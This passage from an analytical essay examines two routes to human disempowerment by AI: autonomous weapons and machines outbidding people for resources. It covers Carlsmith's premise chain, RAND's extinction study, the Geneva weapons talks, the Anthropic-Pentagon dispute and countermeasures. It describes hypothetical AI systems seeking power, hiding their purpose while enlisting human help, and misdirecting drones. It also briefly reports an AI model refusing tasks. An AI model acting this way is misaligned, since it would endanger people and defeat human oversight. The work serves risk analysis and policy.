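Martin says his scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement" rather than rigorous analysis and should not be read as percentages. He gives Misaligned Metrics a 7 for plausibility but warns that it isn't necessarily more than 50 percent likely. He gives Catalytic Conflict a 7 for severity, though he also writes that nuclear war by itself probably does not threaten extinction. Multiplying plausibility by severity would make the spread of weapons the worst danger, with a score of 40, compared with 36 and 35 for the two wars. Martin nevertheless concludes that war is the biggest threat overall, but says the spread of weapons may be comparable.

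The high severity of the Visigoths story also comes mainly from an engineered virus rather than from autonomous weapons. A terrorist cell releases the virus, which kills more than half of humanity. Autonomous weapons matter more in a variant where every cartel and militia can afford them, which leads to state failure and civil war.

Martin rates autonomous drones in a table of eight military technologies, without giving them a score from 1 to 10. He notes that simple versions already exist and that armies can adapt commercial drones. He thinks effective countermeasures are probably possible. Drones might make wars easier to start, but more precise strikes might make escalation less likely. He considers it possible but unlikely that drones would do more damage than a nuclear war, because that would take huge numbers of them, which fits the earlier arithmetic on mass attacks.

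He rates totalitarian takeover as fairly implausible overall, since totalitarian states have been rare and he has seen no good evidence that AI would give them an extreme advantage. The possible advantages he lists in his conclusions include better persuasion and more centralised control, but not that a ruler would need fewer soldiers. Readers who find that last argument convincing have a reason to rate takeover as more likely than he does.

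### Carlsmith's chain of premises

To make his reasoning easier to check, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split it into six premises about the period up to 2070 in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
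| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
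| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. He did not mean either figure to be exact. Using the lowest and highest numbers he found reasonable for each premise gave results from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent.

In his fifth premise, Carlsmith covers both AI systems that seize armed force and systems that seize resources, without saying which is more likely. His premises leave out a dictator with obedient robots and companies that outbid people for land, so the total risk of disempowerment could be well above his figure even if he is right about every premise.

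### Why multiplied estimates move so much

Two people who differ by 30 points on each of five premises can end up more than ten times apart, because five premises at 50 percent multiply to 3 percent and five at 80 percent multiply to 33 percent. Carlsmith's estimate would double if his first five probabilities rose to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, increases of no more than 12 points each.

The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein use two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who assigns 80 percent to each premise gets a 64 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. If the same person splits the argument into five steps and again assigns 80 percent to each, the result falls to about 33 percent, although nothing about the world has changed.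 People should give smaller steps higher probabilities, but it is easy to forget to do so.

Cappelen and Goldstein also list "survival stories", each describing a way humanity could survive. These are a useful check on the probabilities assigned to the premises. If there are five such stories, and each has a 20 percent chance of working if the others have failed, the chance that all five fail is 33 percent. The calculation is the same as for five premises at 80 percent each, but someone who would hesitate to assign 80 percent to a premise might readily assign 20 percent to the matching survival story.

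Dependence between premises can make an even bigger difference. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. If it is fast, each of five premises is 80 percent likely, and if it is slow, each is 20 percent likely. Every premise then has an overall probability of 50 percent, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives 3 percent. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16 percent

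Carlsmith formally avoids this mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises, but it is hard to estimate probabilities that way in practice. To judge his fifth premise, one has to imagine that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and then ask how well people would respond. Such a disaster might frighten governments into acting, or it might be a sign that it was already too late for them to act.

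The steps in the argument from autonomous weapons also depend on one another. If states buy millions of armed robots, they probably distrust each other, and that distrust would also make runaway war more likely and treaties harder to agree on. Dependence between the steps can lower the risk too, since weapons that spread widely would also reach a dictator's opponents.

### RAND's study of extinction

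In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, doubted that probability estimates were much use to policymakers and instead asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this using three known dangers.

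The team concluded that some people would most likely survive a nuclear war, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It considered engineered pathogens a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. Climate change caused by carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them produced without anyone stopping it.

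The team also found that the AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after human society had collapsed.

These results bear only indirectly on disempowerment, because the team deliberately excluded anything short of extinction. A regime with robot soldiers could disempower people without reaching every isolated village, and AI systems could outbid people for farmland without aiming to kill anyone. Two of the four requirements still apply to a takeover by AI systems, which would need to control physical force and eventually maintain it without human help. They could disempower people without meeting the first requirement.

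Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that killing everyone would be easy once people had lost control. An AI in charge could order some people to kill others, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that survivors of a first attack would be safe. But it assumes the AI is already in control, which is the most disputed step.

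### Overlapping scenarios and vague outcomes

The probabilities of the two scenarios can't simply be added, because both could happen. Suppose the weapons scenario has a 6 percent chance and the resources scenario a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one would be 11 percent if they never happened together, but 8 percent if there were a 3 percent chance of both. Martin's story "Let them Eat Cake" is an example of how they can overlap. In it, mass unemployment leaves most people dependent on a basic income or low-paid work, some states use automated police and soldiers to commit atrocities, and part of the elite questions whether people who contribute nothing economically should have political rights. An analyst could count this outcome under either scenario, or mistakenly under both.

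Vaguely defined outcomes cause more disagreement between forecasters than they seem to. Two forecasters might both expect a 2 percent chance of extinction, an 8 percent chance of permanent machine-enforced dictatorship, and a 30 percent chance that people grow richer but lose most of their say. Asked for the chance of "catastrophe", one might still answer 10 percent and the other 40, because only the second counts the last outcome. "Diminished circumstances" is an even harder outcome to judge, since nobody could verify what people might otherwise have had.

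Wording can change forecasts even when the outcome sounds precise. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. If two similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, a single question about "severe disempowerment" can't support fine comparisons.

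### What each method can establish

| Method | Weapons | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | How much certain groups worry about war and misuse | Very little, since the main questions don't separate it out |
| Chain of premises | Which step people disagree about, such as whether machines can replace soldiers | The same for seizure by misaligned AI; outbidding needs a chain of its own |
| Historical precedent | How large wars have become and how often soldiers have refused orders | How people fared when others no longer needed their labour |
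| Formal model | When rivals would delegate decisions to software | When an AI system would take everything, or wages would fall below subsistence |
| Simulation | How particular models behave in invented crises | How particular models share a limited resource |

Of these methods, only historical precedent starts from counted events, but it can mislead at the extremes. Martin cites a very rough estimate, based on battle deaths in past wars, that the background risk of extinction from a major war is around 1 percent. The calculation assumes that war deaths follow a power law, in which enormous wars are rare but never negligibly unlikely, and extends that pattern far beyond the largest war on record. It doesn't account for whether any weapon could kill everyone. RAND found that nuclear weapons probably couldn't, which suggests that the estimate should be lower for wars fought with existing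 weapons. New weapons might raise it again, but past wars don't show by how much.

Soldiers' refusals to obey orders are well documented, but no ruler has yet had a robot army to use instead. The resource scenario also has only partial precedents. Horses, colonised peoples and Qatar's citizens each resemble part of it, but no society has yet been able to do without the work of nearly all its people.

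Researchers can use formal models to prove what follows from assumptions about cases that have never occurred, such as an AI system stronger than every person, but not to show that those assumptions will hold. Simulations such as the nuclear wargames test real AI models, but only in invented situations.

The most useful evidence about outbidding would come from ordinary economic data, such as wages and electricity prices, because the scenario should show up there gradually if it happens at all. Forecasters could revise their estimates of it every year. Seizure by force might give no such warning, so they could learn almost nothing about its likelihood from even twenty years of price data.

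## What could block each route

Each scenario needs several things to happen, so a measure that reliably prevents one of them would block at least part of the route. Other parties must be able to verify compliance, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. The party that must accept the measure is also often the one with the most to lose from it.

| Measure | What it would prevent | Whether others could check it | Who has reason to refuse |
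|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Their spread and use | Rarely before use, sometimes from wreckage | States at war, large arms producers |
| Export controls | Their spread | Chips partly, software hardly at all | Sellers and buyers |
| Suppliers' limits on military use | General AI agents directing weapons | Poorly, on secret networks | Defence ministries |
| Divided command, human posts, legislative oversight | Rule by a small group | At home yes, from abroad hardly | Heads of government |
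| Broad ownership, taxes and transfers | Incomes too low to live on | Yes, by ordinary audits | Present owners, AI companies |
| Ban on AI systems owning property | AI systems building up wealth of their own | Legal title yes, real control no | Companies that rely on AI agents |
| Reserved land and energy | Machines' owners outbidding households | Yes, by meters and land registers | Data centre companies, landowners |
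| Limits on computing power | Rapid growth in the number and strength of AI systems | Large sites yes, small ones no | Countries and companies in the lead |

### The weapons talks in Geneva

If armies bought fewer autonomous weapons, fewer would end up with anyone else. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get autonomous weapons that target people more and more easily unless states prohibit these weapons.

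States have discussed such a prohibition for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. The number of states ready to negotiate from the group's draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

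The experts adopted their text on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes several parts of it, including the statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and the restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, while the draft covered international law as a whole.

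This narrower scope matters for rule by a small group because humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, while human rights law applies when police use force against a peaceful crowd. A treaty based on the September text could therefore limit a state's use of drones against an enemy's civilians without limiting its use of them against its own civilians.

The text went to a Review Conference in Geneva in November, where a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, reports that little of this proposal survived. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. On the last night, the majority dropped the word "protocol" and then any commitment to binding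 rules. At about two in the morning, it offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form. The conference president, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, expects the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

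In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on a treaty. Around 100 supported binding rules at the Review Conference, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). A government gives up very little by voting for a General Assembly resolution, so the 163 votes are probably a poor guide to how many states would accept real limits on their own weapons.

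The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, Anews reports. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had pushed for faster progress, asking for a protocol within one year. But the UN's disarmament chief called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible.

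Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, for example in the General Assembly, where one state cannot block a majority. One precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the UN convention. More than 160 joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty could still make autonomous weapons rarer and less respectable. But in 2025 five European states that border Russia announced they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared an attack. States would presumably be just as tempted to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons when they felt they most needed the weapons.

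### The case against a ban

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is enough. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, whether a person or a program picks the target. The United States also argued, in a 2018 paper for the expert group, that autonomy could spare civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate. Some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's automatic gun, protect people directly. A ban would also restrain only the states that obeyed it. If an obedient army's drones failed under jamming, it could lose to an army that secretly let its software choose targets.

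The argument about cheating is the strongest of these, because jamming gives every army a reason to cheat and software is easy to hide. But it doesn't count against every rule. For example, the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would still allow missile defences. The argument that existing law is enough does little to address the scenarios here, because humanitarian law governs how armies carry out attacks and doesn't limit how many armed machines a ruler may own.

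Voters might support a ban limited to fully autonomous lethal force. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people did not reject military AI in general, and those who thought AI was beneficial were considerably more favourable to its military use.

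Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents see the risks as a reason their own country needs the technology. If so, warnings about autonomous weapons could increase support for buying them. The survey left out Russia, Ukraine and Israel, where opinion might be quite different.

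### What an inspector could see

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it is an autonomous weapon, because that depends on its software, which an army could change in minutes.

The September text adds to this difficulty because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of". If a drone counts as capable whenever a software update would let it choose targets, the definition covers a large share of modern drones, and few armies would accept limits on all of them. If only the installed software counts, a drone could pass an inspection and be updated to choose targets the next day.

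*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article on the blog EJIL: Talk!, finds a similar problem with networks. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. This wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. The group's chair said the meaning was unchanged, but in a network where the sensors feeding each weapon change from hour to hour, nobody could list in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon.

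Wreckage can provide evidence after an attack, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. If investigators could recover a readable computer from one in 50 autonomous attacks, they would have an 18 percent chance of recovering at least one after ten attacks and an 87 percent chance after 100. They could therefore expose a long campaign, but not a stockpile or a single massacre, and encryption would make even a long campaign harder to prove. A treaty could require every weapon to keep a sealed record of who chose each target. However, the September text omits the reference to traceability that could have supported such a rule, and an army would be reluctant to hand an enemy records that revealed its tactics.

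Export controls don't solve the problem either. The main international regimes cover missiles, larger drones and specialised military equipment, but largely leave out general image-recognition software and small commercial computers such as the Jetson Orin. National sanctions against Russia do cover such computers, but Russia has obtained them through resellers. Higher prices would hardly deter a state. Russia's draft strategy aims for about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030, and putting a $249 Jetson in each would cost around $32 million, or about $130 million if smuggling quadrupled the price. Sellers also lose business under the controls, and a country that makes its own chips can ignore them. Controls could do more against small groups, which have fewer suppliers, but they cannot stop anyone from copying the software.

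### The Pentagon's rules and Anthropic's refusal

A state can also limit itself. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, but its 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision. Tan argued in July that the definitions needed an update, not an overhaul, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new text by early December. Other countries can read the directive but can't check how the reviews go. The directive is also a weak restraint on an American president, because the executive branch can rewrite it without asking Congress.

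A company that supplies the military can refuse too. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model on the US government's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

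If a general agent such as Claude chose the targets for thousands of simple drones, it could misdirect them. Keeping such agents from choosing targets would remove one way for AI systems to gain control of armed force.

The government had used two separate laws against Anthropic, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited reported cases of the model refusing tasks,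 though Anthropic later resolved these.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fell out of favour. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

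Meanwhile, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products. One company's refusal does little if a competitor will supply what it withholds, and the dispute has made refusing look expensive. A supplier may also be unable to check what happens on a classified network. The government's side has a serious argument too. If a company can change the software an army relies on, the head of that company might one day control the army, as in the scenarios where AI has a hidden loyalty. One could also argue that voters, not a company, should decide how their army fights. Both points support having a legislature set the limits by law more than they support leaving them to whoever runs the Pentagon.

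### Dividing control of the machines

Divided command works best if the separate forces answer to different people. In the United States, governors command their states' National Guard units, so a president who wanted to use machines against the public might face machines he does not command. But a president can take over the Guard in some circumstances, as one did in California in 2025 over the governor's objection.

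Armies have good military reasons to centralize control of autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set deadlines for it two months later. A single command might make the weapons easier for Congress to oversee. But if it came to direct most of the country's armed machines, someone could misuse them with the agreement of fewer people.

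A second protection is to keep people in jobs that the machines depend on. Suppose an army's robots get ammunition from ten depots, and a ruler who wants to use them against the public needs at least six. One officer controls each depot, and each officer has an independent 50 percent chance of agreeing to open it. The ruler then has a 38 percent chance of success. If all three of three such officers must agree at each depot, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. But if the ruler can choose officers who each have a 95 percent chance of agreeing, it rises to 99 percent, even with three officers at every depot. Who appoints the officers therefore matters more than how many there are. The main military objection is that requiring their agreement would slow down the response to an invasion as well as a coup.

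Legislatures have traditionally controlled armies through money. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wanted to keep an army against Congress's will would soon be unable to pay the soldiers. Robots don't need wages, so cutting the budget would stop repairs and new purchases but leave the government with the machines it had already bought. A legislature that wants to keep its influence would have to act earlier, by limiting how many machines the government may buy and requiring its consent to changes in the software that determines whose orders the machines follow. Inspectors who answer to the legislature could check compliance with both rules. These controls could fail because the ruler's own party may control the legislature, and because secrecy about weapons makes it easy to keep inspectors out.

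### Keeping people's incomes above the cost of living

Most of the measures against being priced out of necessities are familiar economic policies, such as spreading the ownership of capital. The worker in the earlier example needed $26,000 in capital to make up for low wages. Perhaps 2.3 billion adults have less than $10,000. Giving each of them $26,000 would cost about $60 trillion, or roughly half of the world's annual output. No government could pay for that at once. Governments could spread ownership more cheaply by taking shares in AI companies before the companies become very valuable and holding them for their citizens.

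The main objection is that broad ownership may not last. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and company insiders and a few investors ended up with much of the property. A public fund can forbid people to sell their shares, but then their payments depend on politicians. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved it. The state's supreme court upheld his decision.

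Taxes and transfers would have the same purpose without changing who owns the companies. A tax on data centres' electricity use would be easy to check, because meters are harder to manipulate than profits. Paying 2.3 billion people $1,300 a year would cost about $3 trillion. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so a tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise only $49 billion a year, even if it didn't reduce their use. If their use doubled six times, the same tax would raise $3.1 trillion. Revenue would therefore grow with the problem, although the cost of living would probably have risen too.

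Companies could avoid the tax by moving to countries without it. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large companies, which shows that governments can cooperate to prevent this, but the United States later won an exemption for its own multinationals. The tax would also do nothing for people in poor countries unless the governments collecting it sent the money abroad. Kulveit and colleagues would object that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to keep paying them.

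### Limiting what machines can own, buy and use

No major legal system lets an AI system own property in its own name, so a ban on AI ownership would mostly preserve the present law. It would prevent an AI system from openly building up wealth for itself. Salib and Goldstein propose the opposite, which is to give AI systems property rights so that they have something to lose. But an AI system can control property without owning it. A register can show that a person owns a company, but not whether that person just signs whatever an AI system recommends. The ban would also not stop companies from outbidding households on behalf of human shareholders.

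Reserving land and energy for people would directly address the risk of their being outbid. A government could protect farmland from other uses, or guarantee households a fixed amount of electricity at a fixed price before data centres could buy any. Households use roughly a quarter of the world's electricity, so a guarantee at today's level would leave most of it for other users. Compliance would be easy to check with land registers and electricity meters. Texas's pause on grid approvals is a partial precedent.

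But a poor family might prefer the money, and if a data centre would pay ten times the fixed price for their electricity, a ban on selling it would deny them a large income. If the law lets them rent out the allowance but never sell the right to it, they can take the money this year and still have heating next year. The allowance then works like the land and solar panels in the earlier example, whose owner had almost no shortfall. Landowners and AI companies would oppose the reserve, and so might a government that feared a rival with no reserve would grow its AI industry faster.

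Limits on computing power would act earlier in both scenarios. With fewer chips, there would be fewer AI workers to push down wages, and developers would find it harder to build a system strong enough to take resources or weapons by force. Limiting the number of copies could also prevent the dilution that Lo and Zhao describe and let people keep some influence over how AI systems behave.

A limit on large computing sites may be the easiest to check of all the measures against AI systems gaining too much power. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Such a limit would do very little against small autonomous drones, because each one needs only a cheap computer.

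Better software would gradually weaken the limit on computing power, however. If programmers halved the computing power needed for a given task every year, the same chips would do about 1,000 times as much work after ten years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and at some point it would start to rule out systems that people already relied on. The countries and companies with the most computing power would have the most to give up. A country that was behind might welcome a limit on the leader but refuse one that kept it in second place. A limit on one country alone would move some of the work abroad, so an effective limit would need at least the United States and China to agree and to let each other check compliance.
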